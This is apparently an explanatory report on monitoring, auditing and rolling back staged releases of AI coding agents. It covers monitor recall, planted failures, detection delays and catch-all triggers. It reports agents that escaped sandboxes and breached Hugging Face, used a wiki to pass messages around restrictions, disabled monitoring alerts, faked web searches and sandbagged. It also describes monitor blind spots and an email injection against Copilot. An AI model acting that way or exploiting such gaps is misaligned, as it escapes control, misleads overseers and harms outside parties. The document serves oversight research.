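Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some services. A second model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The sessions came from OpenAI's own staff and included only cases with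 a complete record of the code, so a company with poorer records should expect less realistic simulations.

### Two hundred measures at once

Since nobody knows where an unforeseen failure will show up, the invented company might compare the versions on 200 measures, from commands per session to failed tests in each programming language. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a measure looks worse at the 1 percent significance level. Even if the versions are equally good, it should expect an average of two false alarms each time it checks all 200. If the measures were independent, 87 percent of these checks would produce at least one false alarm.

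A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests. Each of the 200 measures gets 0.005 percent, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in one look at or below 1 percent. This makes each test less sensitive. A measure needs a z-score of about 3.9 instead of 2.3 to raise an alarm, so detecting a given difference with the same reliability takes about 2.2 times as many sessions. The correction is also stricter than necessary when measures are correlated, as the number of commands and the length of a session are.

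Alternatively, the company could test every measure at the 1 percent level on Monday's sessions, then retest only the suspicious ones at 1 percent on Tuesday's. With 200 harmless measures, at least one would look bad by chance on both days in about one of every 50 such pairs of days. Retesting adds only a day's delay, but a cause that lasts from Monday to Tuesday, such as a public holiday, can still produce a false alarm. If the company checks the results repeatedly, it also needs one of the sequential tests described earlier.

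The uncorrected list is good enough for deciding what to read, because an engineer can look into two false alarms in a morning. Only a measure that triggers a rollback needs to meet the stricter standard.

### Testing for harm instead of change

Many differences between groups of sessions are harmless. People from a waiting list will use different programming languages from the company's staff, so a test that flags any change in the requests would raise an alarm on the first day. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (Arnold, Boston and colleagues, 2020) warns that changes in a model's inputs are fairly easy to detect but don't necessarily make the model less accurate, so alarms based on them can produce many false positives. It adds that automatic rollback needs a meaningful measure of quality, which many deployments lack.

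Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed raising an alarm only when performance worsens by more than a tolerance set in advance. The invented company could apply their method as follows:

1. Define a bad session as one in which a reviewer judges that the agent failed or harmed the user, for whatever reason.
2. Estimate the rate of bad sessions in an earlier stage and calculate an upper bound on it.
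3. Choose how much worse the rate may become.
4. After each batch of reviews in the new stage, calculate a lower bound on the average rate so far.
5. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the earlier upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound must stay valid no matter how often the company checks it, as in the always-valid tests described earlier. The limit on false alarms then holds however the users or their requests have changed.

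An experiment in Podkopaev and Ramdas shows why it helps to measure harm directly. They distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and gave them to a model trained on clean images. Only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person.

Suppose reviewers judged 3 percent of 7,000 staff sessions to be bad, which gives an upper bound of about 3.4 percent on the true rate. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the rate for outside users passes 4.4 percent. If that lower bound lies about three standard errors below the observed rate and reviewers read 500 sessions a day, a true rate of 6 percent would set off the alarm after about four days. A true rate of 5 percent would take about 24 days, longer than the 15-day stage. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*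 (2023) shows formally that smaller increases in harm take longer to detect on average.

The main burden is on reviewers' time, since the method needs reliable judgements of real sessions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by having a model judge many sessions and using a few human judgements to correct the model's bias. Suppose the model rates 6 percent of the sessions people haven't read as bad. On the sessions people have read, it rates 5 percent as bad and they rate 4 percent as bad. The model's rate is one percentage point too high on those sessions, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 1, or 5 percent.

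The saving was modest in their test on a small question-answering language model. The researchers made the questions harder from step 200, and the error rate passed its limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the older method, which used only the true labels. The delay was partly because both methods average over the whole period, so a long run of good results dilutes the bad ones. Stronger labelling models gave earlier alarms.

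An average also hides harm to a few people, because a new failure in one session in 1,000 raises the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, far below the tolerance. After an alarm, the company still has to find the cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's data, because either can produce the same shift. For example, if a file-reading tool has begun cutting long files short, restoring the old model may not fix the problem.

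### Limits on effects

The company can also forbid some outcomes inside the permitted environment, whatever their cause, and treat them like a crossing of the boundary. For example, it could forbid an agent that manages user accounts from changing any account the user did not name. The rule would apply whether the agent misunderstood a request, followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or made the change for a reason nobody had thought of.

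Qi and colleagues recount that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Someone writing failure criteria beforehand might not have thought of such emails, but could easily have written that no data may go to a recipient the user has not approved.

To enforce such a limit, the company lists what the agent is able to change, records its state before and after each session, and compares the difference with the user's request. Some innocent actions will break almost any limit:

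| Effect | Limit in the invented plan | Innocent action that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | No change to an account the user did not name | The user asks the agent to "give the new team access" |
| Deletions | Nothing deleted outside the user's project | A standard tool clears its own temporary folder |
| Recipients | No data sent to an address the user did not approve | The user's own program sends an automatic crash report |
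| Amount | No more than 500 files changed in one session | The user renames something that appears throughout a large project |

Comparing the agent's effects with the user's request is the hard part, because users rarely name everything they want changed. The agent could first list the accounts and folders it expects to change and ask the user to approve the list. The company would then treat any change beyond that list as a failure. This works less well if users approve long lists without reading them.

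If innocent actions break a limit in 2 percent of sessions, limited outside access would produce 400 flags a day. The company should therefore apply the limits during staff use first and write narrow exceptions for the common innocent actions. For example, permission to clear one temporary folder is safer than permission for any deletion a standard tool requests.

Limits on an agent's effects miss harm that stays within those limits. An agent can add a security flaw to the file the user asked it to edit. It can also read a password without changing anything, so the company needs separate limits on what the agent reads.

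### Reading sessions with an open question

The company's reviewers already read 500 sessions a day to count false reports about tests. They could also answer an open question about each session, such as "Did anything happen here that the user, the company or an outsider would object to?" The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off were in effect answering a question like this.

To make the answers useful, an engineer could group similar ones every week, name any pattern that recurs and write a definition that other reviewers can apply. The company would then count the pattern like any other failure. Williams and colleagues follow the same sequence with an automated auditor. When the auditor finds a new kind of misbehaviour that matters, they write fixed grading instructions for it and measure how often it occurs.

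Their example is "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It would be hard to think of a test for this in advance. When the researchers later ran their audit on replayed conversations, it found the behaviour, so it could have done so before release. This is one fairly common failure, and they consider it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

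They also calculated how rare a new behaviour could be before the audit was likely to miss it. They assumed that the auditor notices any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour has a 99.5 percent chance of occurring that often if its expected number of occurrences is 20. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, that is a frequency of 0.003 percent, or 1 in 35,000. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

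The invented company's sample is much smaller. In a 15-day stage, its reviewers read 7,500 sessions, so by the same calculation they could reliably find only failures that occur in at least 1 session in 375. If they recognised a new failure the first time they saw it, the rule of three would lower that threshold to 1 in 2,500, but a failure at that rate would still occur 800 times a day under general access.

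A model can read far more sessions than human reviewers can. At an assumed price of two cents a session, reading every session would cost $400 a day during limited outside access and $40,000 a day under general access. But the model may miss the same problems the agent does, especially if both come from the same developer. People should therefore read a random sample of the sessions the model did not flag, which is also the main way to measure what the monitoring misses.

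### Grouping sessions to find new patterns

Some patterns are visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find them. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title for analysts to browse. Anthropic used Clio to watch for "unknown unknowns" when it launched new capabilities and before major world events. It also compared the groups with the results of its safety classifiers to find harmless conversations the classifiers had flagged and harmful ones they had missed.

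In one case, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similarly built prompts to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the repeated prompt structure revealed the network. A reviewer reading 500 random conversations might not have seen two from the network, and so would have missed the repetition.

Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic let METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford study about 250,000 conversations each, from April and May 2026. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers wrote the questions, a system inside Anthropic analysed the conversations, and only aggregate findings left the company. Outside researchers may think of questions that a developer's own staff would not, but under this arrangement they cannot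 check an interesting case themselves.

Where a developer offers no such access, outsiders have to use public data. OpenAI points out that laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so the public data were still informative.

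Grouping sessions helps find patterns that many of them share, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous session, which may resemble no others or be placed in a large group with a harmless-sounding title.

### The privacy objection

All this reading may invade users' privacy. A coding agent's sessions can contain trade secrets, passwords and data about the users' own customers, who never agreed to the monitoring. Anthropic keeps people away from the raw text where possible. According to its *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio removes private details and extracts only general patterns. If a group of conversations suggests prohibited activity, staff can review individual accounts, but only if they have a legitimate safety reason.

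Privacy protections make some failures harder to find. The results published in *Clio* exclude business customers, and the main replay study at OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed the company to use their data. A failure that occurs mainly with attached files would not have appeared in that study. A developer should list such exclusions in the release plan and cover them another way, such as with limits on effects, which do not require anyone to read a conversation.

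A staged release makes the conflict easier to manage. The invented company can ask the 4,000 programmers who apply for limited outside access to let reviewers read their sessions, and turn down anyone who refuses. Once it reaches general access, it can rely mostly on grouped summaries and read a full session only after a flag or a complaint. Programmers who agree to have their sessions read may handle less sensitive work than those who refuse, so the early stages would still reveal little about how the agent behaves in a hospital or a bank. Automatically removing passwords and names before anyone reads a session would reduce the intrusion on third parties, but not end it.

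### Judging whole sessions

The hypothetical coding agent is allowed to read a settings file and post a bug report. If the file contains a password and the agent copies it into the report, the agent has leaked the password even though each action was permitted. Qi and colleagues argue that developers should judge an agent by its whole sequence of actions, partly because a minor early error can grow into a serious one several steps later.

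To review a whole session, the company gives a person or a model the user's request, the full log and a record of what changed, and asks whether the actions together match the request. The company can also keep running totals of deleted files, data sent and blocked commands. A single blocked command is usually a mistake, but 40 in one session suggest the agent is looking for a way around the block.

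Whole-session review can produce fewer false alarms. Suppose each session contains 40 actions and a monitor wrongly flags 1 harmless action in 1,000. During limited outside access, the monitor would check 800,000 actions a day and raise 800 false alarms. A monitor that reviewed the same activity as 20,000 whole sessions, and wrongly flagged 1 harmless session in 1,000, would raise 20. This comparison somewhat favors whole-session review, because a long session is harder to judge than a single action.

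A review of a whole session usually comes after the damage. A check on a single action can block that action before it does damage, so the company needs both. A task can also span several sessions. Someone can spread it over five accounts, and in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in one attack. The company should therefore also group sessions that share an account, a target or a communication channel, and review each group as a whole.

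### Catch-all triggers

Detecting something strange achieves little if nobody has to act on it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several recent tests for harmful change and finds that none connects its results to an operational response. A catch-all trigger makes that connection by requiring a pause when nobody can explain an event, so the plan does not need to anticipate the cause.

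The invented company writes four, and makes the engineer on call responsible for all of them:

| Event | What counts | First action | When to pause the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained serious event | Lost data, an exposed secret or contact with an outside system, where no named criterion applies | Within one hour, admit no new users and withdraw the permission involved | No accepted explanation after four hours |
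| Missing logs | A gap in the record of any session linked to a serious event or complaint | The same | Engineers cannot reconstruct the session from another source within four hours |
| Credible outside report | A report of serious harm with a log, a session number or steps that engineers can repeat, or similar reports from two unconnected people | Within four hours, admit no new users | Engineers have neither explained nor disproved it after 24 hours |
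| Near misses | Eight in a week | Within four hours, admit no new users | No accepted explanation after 48 hours |

The trigger for missing logs adds to the company's existing one, which blocks new sessions when logging fails in more than 1 percent of them. A single missing log would not set off that existing trigger, but it may have been the only record of a serious event. Outside reports need some supporting evidence, because otherwise a competitor could stop a release by emailing an unsupported claim.

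A near miss is an event in which a barrier, an alert user or luck prevented harm. For example, a user might refuse an unauthorised deletion, or a network block might stop an unapproved connection. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give earlier evidence.

The company can set the threshold from its own record. If limited outside access normally produces three near misses a week, and they occur independently, a trigger set at eight or more would fire by chance in about 1 week in 85. If the rate tripled, it would fire in about two weeks out of three.

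The threshold should grow more slowly than the release. With ten times as many sessions, 30 near misses a week would be normal, and a threshold of 44 would give about the same rate of false alarms. The weekly count would almost never reach the proportional threshold of 80, even if the rate of near misses doubled. The company also has to count near misses consistently, since a manager who wants to avoid a pause could reclassify a few as routine.

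How strict a catch-all trigger is depends on what counts as an explanation. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were passing messages through the package service, but on-call staff still let the test continue. A rule that allowed any plausible explanation might have led to the same decision. The invented company therefore accepts an explanation only if engineers can reproduce the event from its supposed cause or point to a log entry for every step. An engineer who does not work on the release must also agree. After accepting an explanation, the company writes a named criterion for that failure, so that a repeat sets off a specific trigger.

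Complex software constantly does things that nobody can explain, but whether such triggers would stop every release depends on the size of the stage. Suppose an event that looks serious and fits no named criterion occurs once in a million sessions, and engineers explain nine out of ten such events within four hours. That leaves an average of one event per ten million sessions still unexplained after four hours.

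| Stage of the invented release | Such events | Full pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Limited outside access, 15 days | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Wider outside access, 15 days | 3 | 0.3 |
| General access, every 15 days | 30 | 3 |

The triggers would rarely interrupt anyone in the early stages, but under general access they would stop the product for 400,000 people about once every five days, and the company would probably abandon the triggers within a month. It needs a narrower response for that stage. It could withdraw only the permission involved, or return only the affected type of user to the previous version, and keep the full pause for an event that recurs or that engineers cannot contain. It should write this change into the plan before general access begins.

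## Measuring what the monitoring misses

The invented company's triggers only work if someone or something detects the failure. If a week passes without a confirmed failure, either the agent behaved well or the monitor missed the agent's failures. To judge which is more likely, the company needs to know the monitor's recall, the share of real failures it flags.

### What a quiet monitor is worth

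If a monitor with recall r flags no real failures on a given day, the rule of three puts the upper bound on that day's failures at 3/r. This is about 4 failures if recall is 80 percent, 30 if 10 percent, and 300 if 1 percent. If somebody has switched the monitor off, r is zero and there is no upper bound.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, separate two claims that a developer should be able to support. One is coverage, meaning that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its agents internally. The other is capability, meaning that a monitor would detect serious misbehaviour if it occurred. If the invented company's monitor covers 90 percent of sessions and flags 80 percent of the failures in them, its overall recall is 72 percent, provided that failures are no more common in the sessions it doesn't cover.

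Several monitors in 2026 had gaps in their coverage. By March, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had analysed tens of millions of their task records over five months without a highest-severity alert, according to Blockchain.News (2026). This record was no evidence about the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors there. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the monitoring of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that about 10 percent of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

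Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents occurred in internal traffic of which it reviewed only a 0.2 percent sample. If Anthropic sampled runs independently at that rate, it had about a 1 percent chance of reviewing any of the six runs that reached real organisations' systems.

Monitoring coverage can also shrink during a stage. If a monitor stops sending alerts, the dashboard looks the same as it would if the agent had stopped misbehaving. Ghaffary (October 2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off some of its alerts while doing two coding tasks.

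The hypothetical company checks coverage each day by comparing the number of sessions its servers ran with the number its monitor scored, using figures from separate systems. The monitor's capability is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the failures it missed.

### Random audits

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Classifiers that use little compute first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI then sends a random 5 percent of the activity they do not flag to a more thorough AI reviewer, because it is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. According to NDTV Profit, frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go straight to the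 reviewer. The 5 percent sample can show what the classifiers miss, but a separate audit is needed to find what the reviewer misses.

Suppose the invented company audits 100,000 of the roughly 2,000,000 unflagged sessions on a day of general access and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed 60 failures that day:

3 ÷ 100,000 × 2,000,000 = 60

If the auditors recognise only half of the failures they read, the bound rises to 120.

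One clean day of auditing therefore gives little assurance about recall. If the monitor's flags led to 16 confirmed failures that day and the monitor missed up to 60 more, its recall could be as low as 16/76, or 21 percent. After 15 clean days at the same audit rate, the company has audited 1,500,000 sessions, and the bound falls to four missed failures a day. Recall is then at least 16/20, or 80 percent, if the auditors miss nothing.

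Each failure the audit finds represents about 20 missed failures, because the company read one session in 20. Finding two in a day would suggest about 40 missed failures and a recall of 29 percent. This estimate is very rough, since two in the sample is consistent with anything from about 5 to 144 missed failures.

The company can learn more about risky sessions from the same number of audits by sampling them more heavily. Suppose the agent deleted data or used the internet in 200,000 of the day's sessions. The company audits 50,000 of these and 50,000 of the other 1,800,000. If it finds no missed failures, the bound is 12 in the risky group and 108 in the rest. Compared with sampling all sessions at the same rate, this tells the company more about the sessions where a failure would probably do the most damage and less about the others. Each failure found in the risky group represents 4,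 and each one found in the rest represents 36, so engineers need to weight the two counts before adding them.

People could not do this work by hand. At five minutes each, reviewing 100,000 sessions a day would take more than 8,000 hours of work daily, whereas using a model at two cents a session would cost $2,000 a day. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well models do this, using records of agents' work that METR had collected and human reviewers had labelled. When the models were set to wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless records, the best ones caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task's scoring, and about 80 percent of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

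Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but do not seem a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Even estimating is difficult when failures are rare. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the invented company's audit would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. If the monitor missed four failures a day, the audit sample would contain one of them about every five days. The company would need people to check the flags, or an auditor that raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures.

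### Planted failures

The company can also test the monitor on failures its engineers create. They copy the records of real sessions, edit some to show the agent leaking a password or deleting a file without permission, and add them to the monitor's queue. If the monitor flags 170 of 200 edited records, its recall on these examples is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 90 percent. If it flags 17 of 20, the estimate is the same but the interval is wider, about 62 to 97 percent.

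OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other GPT-5.6 models, although OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. It did not publish numerical detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell what share of cases the Sol-based monitors missed.

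A single recall figure can mislead when the mix of failure types in the planted examples differs from the mix in real failures. Suppose the monitor flags 95 of 100 planted deletions and 40 of 100 planted leaks, for an overall recall of 67.5 percent. If nine in ten real failures are leaks, its recall in practice is 45.5 percent. The company should report a separate figure for each kind of failure.

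Planted examples may also be easier to spot than real ones. In the data that Hall and Thompson used, the sandbagging cases typically came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, and the instruction was then edited out of the model's reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different traces. A language-model monitor may also detect that a record is artificial. Making small edits to genuine sessions reduces that problem, but planted examples can still cover only failures that somebody has thought of.

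The planted records should include the agent's reasoning if the monitor normally reads it. According to Diario TI, METR examined an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and found that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it had access to the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it did not. The reasoning may have led the monitor to classify the actions as justified. A company that planted only the commands could measure a recall of 50 percent when the monitor's recall in use is 1 percent.

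A monitor can flag a failure correctly without anyone responding. When OpenAI described its system in October 2026, only alerts from frontier training could reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from its other traffic reached people during working hours, except that OpenAI had left alerts off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms. The invented company therefore plants some failures at night and at weekends, and records the share the monitor flags and the share a person acts on before the deadline. One engineer who isn't on call keeps the list of planted records, so nobody counts them as real failures or rolls back a release because of them.

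### Replaying a known incident

In a replay, engineers feed the records of a past failure to the current monitor and note when it first raises an alarm. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, its new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach. The company said it believed this would have given responders time to interrupt the agents, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

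The result shows that the new system can recognise this incident, but it probably overstates how well the system would do on a new one, because engineers who have studied an incident know which signs matter. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had improved its monitor's recall for the behaviour in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". That passage is about the monitor OpenAI used to investigate, but if any of the improvement carried over to the October system, OpenAI tested that system partly on a case it had learned from.

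A replay also assumes that the monitor is running and that somebody acts on the alert. The monitor was not running during the original tests, and the on-call staff let the test continue in June. A replay cannot show how the agents would have reacted if someone had cut off their first route. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no outside check of it has appeared.

A developer can get a fairer estimate by testing the monitor on failures that weren't used to adjust it. Suppose the invented company has records of 12 failures. If engineers adjust the monitor using all 12 and then replay them, it might catch 11, or 92 percent. Instead, they could set aside one failure, adjust the monitor using the other 11, replay the one they set aside, and repeat this for each of the 12. If the monitor catches only seven this way, the better estimate of its recall is 58 percent. Engineers should set similar failures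 aside together. Otherwise, adjusting the monitor to catch one leaked password could also help it catch the next, and the test wouldn't measure how well it catches a new kind of leak.

### Comparing two monitors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. A developer can use the same reasoning with two monitors that examine the same sessions.

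Suppose the first monitor flags 40 real failures, the second flags 30, and 24 are on both lists. The first monitor caught 24 of the 30 failures that the second one found, or 80 percent. If it also caught 80 percent of all failures, its 40 are 80 percent of 50. The general formula is

estimated total = (flagged by the first × flagged by the second) ÷ flagged by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together the monitors found 46 different failures, so they missed about four.

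| | Second monitor flagged it | Second monitor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor flagged it | 24 | 16 |
| First monitor missed it | 6 | about 4 (estimated) |

With counts this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about five in either direction, though the true total can't be lower than the 46 already found. Reviewers also have to remove false alarms before anyone applies the formula. If each list had ten false alarms that weren't on the other, the estimate would be 50 × 40 ÷ 24, or about 83.

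The formula assumes that a failure missed by one monitor is no harder than any other for the second monitor to catch. Two language models that read the same records are likely to break this assumption. Suppose there were another 25 failures that neither monitor could recognise. The lists and the estimate of 50 would stay the same, but the true total would be 75. The monitors would have missed 29 failures instead of four, and the first monitor's recall would be 53 percent instead of 80 percent.

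Monitors could realistically share blind spots, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI models to monitor agents and depend heavily on reading the agents' reasoning, as Diario TI points out. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, quoted by Hall and Thompson, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. A second monitor with the same tendency would accept the same excuses from the agent.

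The company can make the monitors' mistakes less alike by giving them different evidence. One could be given the agent's reasoning and commands, and the other only network records and changed files. Using models from different developers may also help. The monitors may still tend to miss the same failures, which would make the estimate of four missed failures too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. However, if each monitor specialises in a different kind of failure, their lists will overlap less and the estimate could be too high.

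The invented company can include these measurements in its gate for general access. For each serious kind of failure, it requires a recall of at least 70 percent on planted examples, using the lower figure when two methods disagree. Once the stage begins, it also plants 50 failures every week. If recall fell from 80 to 40 percent while the agent kept failing at the same rate, the number of confirmed failures would halve, and a company that had stopped measuring recall might conclude that the agent had improved.

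### How long real failures went unrecognised

A monitor that eventually flags every failure may still be too slow to prevent harm. Detection delay is the time between when a failure starts and when the developer recognises it. Public disclosure can come before or after the developer recognises the failure, so the two dates need separate columns.

| Incident in 2026 | Start | Who noticed first | Developer recognised it | Public disclosure | Detection delay |
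|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models reach real systems during cybersecurity tests | April | Anthropic, searching old records | July | July | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents post messages on a German programming wiki | May | The wiki's moderator | By September | September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | 26 May (internet); 11 July (breach) | An OpenAI team saw the internet access in late May | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 55 days from the internet access; 9 from the breach |
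| An Anthropic model sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI's monitor, within 15 minutes | A person began a review three minutes later | Late September | About 18 minutes |

The September incident went far better than the others. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model got as far as contacting an outside chatbot. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

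This was a live test of the monitoring, so it is better evidence than the replay, but it is only one case. Even a monitor with a recall of 5 percent would catch a single failure 5 percent of the time, and the table omits any failures that no one detected. The table probably also understates delays, because a failure that began in June and remains hidden has no row.

Much of the difference between the rows seems to come from monitoring coverage. OpenAI monitored the training run that included the September model. The Hugging Face agents ran in tests without misalignment monitors, and Anthropic sampled 0.2 percent of the traffic that included its cybersecurity tests. A better monitor would have made little difference in the last two cases unless the company had run it on the relevant sessions.

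Besides poor recall, slow communication between teams contributed to the delay, and better recall would not have fixed that. An internal team at OpenAI had seen warning signs in May, and the company admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September the alert met this target. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the monitored models' computing use.

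If the invented agent caused 20 failures a day under general access, a delay of 18 minutes would allow about a quarter of one failure on average. A delay of nine days would allow 180, and 72 days would allow 1,440. Staffing alone can add days to the delay. If the company answered alerts only in working hours, an alert at six on a Friday evening would wait 63 hours, and about 52 more failures would occur in that time.

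### Reports from outside

No automated system caught any of the wiki incident, and an outsider was the first to notice it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to have read-only internet access found in May that they could write to the site. They used it as a message board and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* adds that he restored the front page nine times and spent five weeks cleaning up after the activity stopped on 22 June. Four outside researchers later found the messages by working out what kind of site such agents would look for.

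Hugging Face also found the attack on its own systems and announced it on 16 July, blaming an "autonomous AI agent system". According to The Decoder, OpenAI realised only after this announcement that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face had already involved the FBI by the time the companies spoke, around 20 July.

Both victims had evidence before they knew which developer to contact. In the wiki's logs, addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, weeks after the activity began. The invented company already treats a credible outside report as a trigger, but this is of little use to someone who can't tell whose agent is on their site. The company could publish the network addresses its hosted agents connect from and a contact that is staffed at all hours. A victim could then send a time and an address, and engineers could look up the session. This would not work for agents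 that run on customers' own computers, because their traffic comes from the customers' addresses.

The company should test this channel the same way it tests the monitor. An employee who isn't on the release team could send a realistic report from a personal email address on a Sunday and measure how long the report takes to reach the engineer on call.

Disclosures by other developers are another outside source, as OpenAI's was for Anthropic in July. In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenAI post about a similar error at Irregular, the outside partner involved in Anthropic's tests. A test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, the fictional target shared its name with a real site, and one of OpenAI's models exploited that site. In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which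 covers how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose such cases. The invented company could require its engineers to search its logs for the same pattern within seven days of any such disclosure.

Confirmed outside reports give the company another estimate of recall. If outsiders report 20 real failures and the monitor had already flagged six of them, it catches about 30 percent of the failures that outsiders notice. People are less likely than another AI model to share the monitor's blind spots, so this estimate is a useful check on the comparison between two monitors. But it leaves out any failure that the victims overlook, as at least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's incidents did.

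## Stopping, rolling back and restarting a release

Once the invented company recognises a failure, it has to decide how much of the release to stop. It needs to stop enough to end the failure, but stopping more than that disrupts people the failure would never have reached.

### Six actions

| Action, from least to most drastic | What users lose | Invented failure it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a session | One task, until somebody reviews it | The agent tries 40 blocked commands in one session |
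| Remove a tool or permission | One ability, for everyone | The filter for malicious instructions fails, so the agent loses internet access |
| Restrict users | The agent, for some people | The agent damages one unusual type of project |
| Return to the earlier stage | The wider permissions, and access for people admitted since | The agent exceeds its limits in tests of attacking computer systems |
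| Restore the earlier version | The new version's improvements | Reviewers count 26 false reports about tests in a week |
| Withdraw the system | Everything | Both versions send data to outside addresses, and nobody knows why |

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a similar range of actions for developers that host their own models. It groups them into restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its abilities, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. Some actions, such as capping requests per hour or ending each session after a set number of answers, are milder than anything in the table except a paused session.

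In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on requests. The change makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, without having to change the model or end anyone's access.

A developer can also shut a model down to different degrees, by taking it off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, deleting it, or barring its return until an independent reviewer agrees. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too, if it can't tell whether they have the same fault.

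Since 2023, developers have added actions that affect a single task or request. OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a long-running session and ask the user to look at it. When a safety filter blocks a request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. This in effect rolls back the model for that request, and the user still gets an answer.

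A developer can take a narrow action, such as cutting off some users, only if it has prepared for it. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The invented company can't foresee every group it may need to cut off, but it can check before each stage that it is able to select users by country, type of project and permissions.

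### The harm formula

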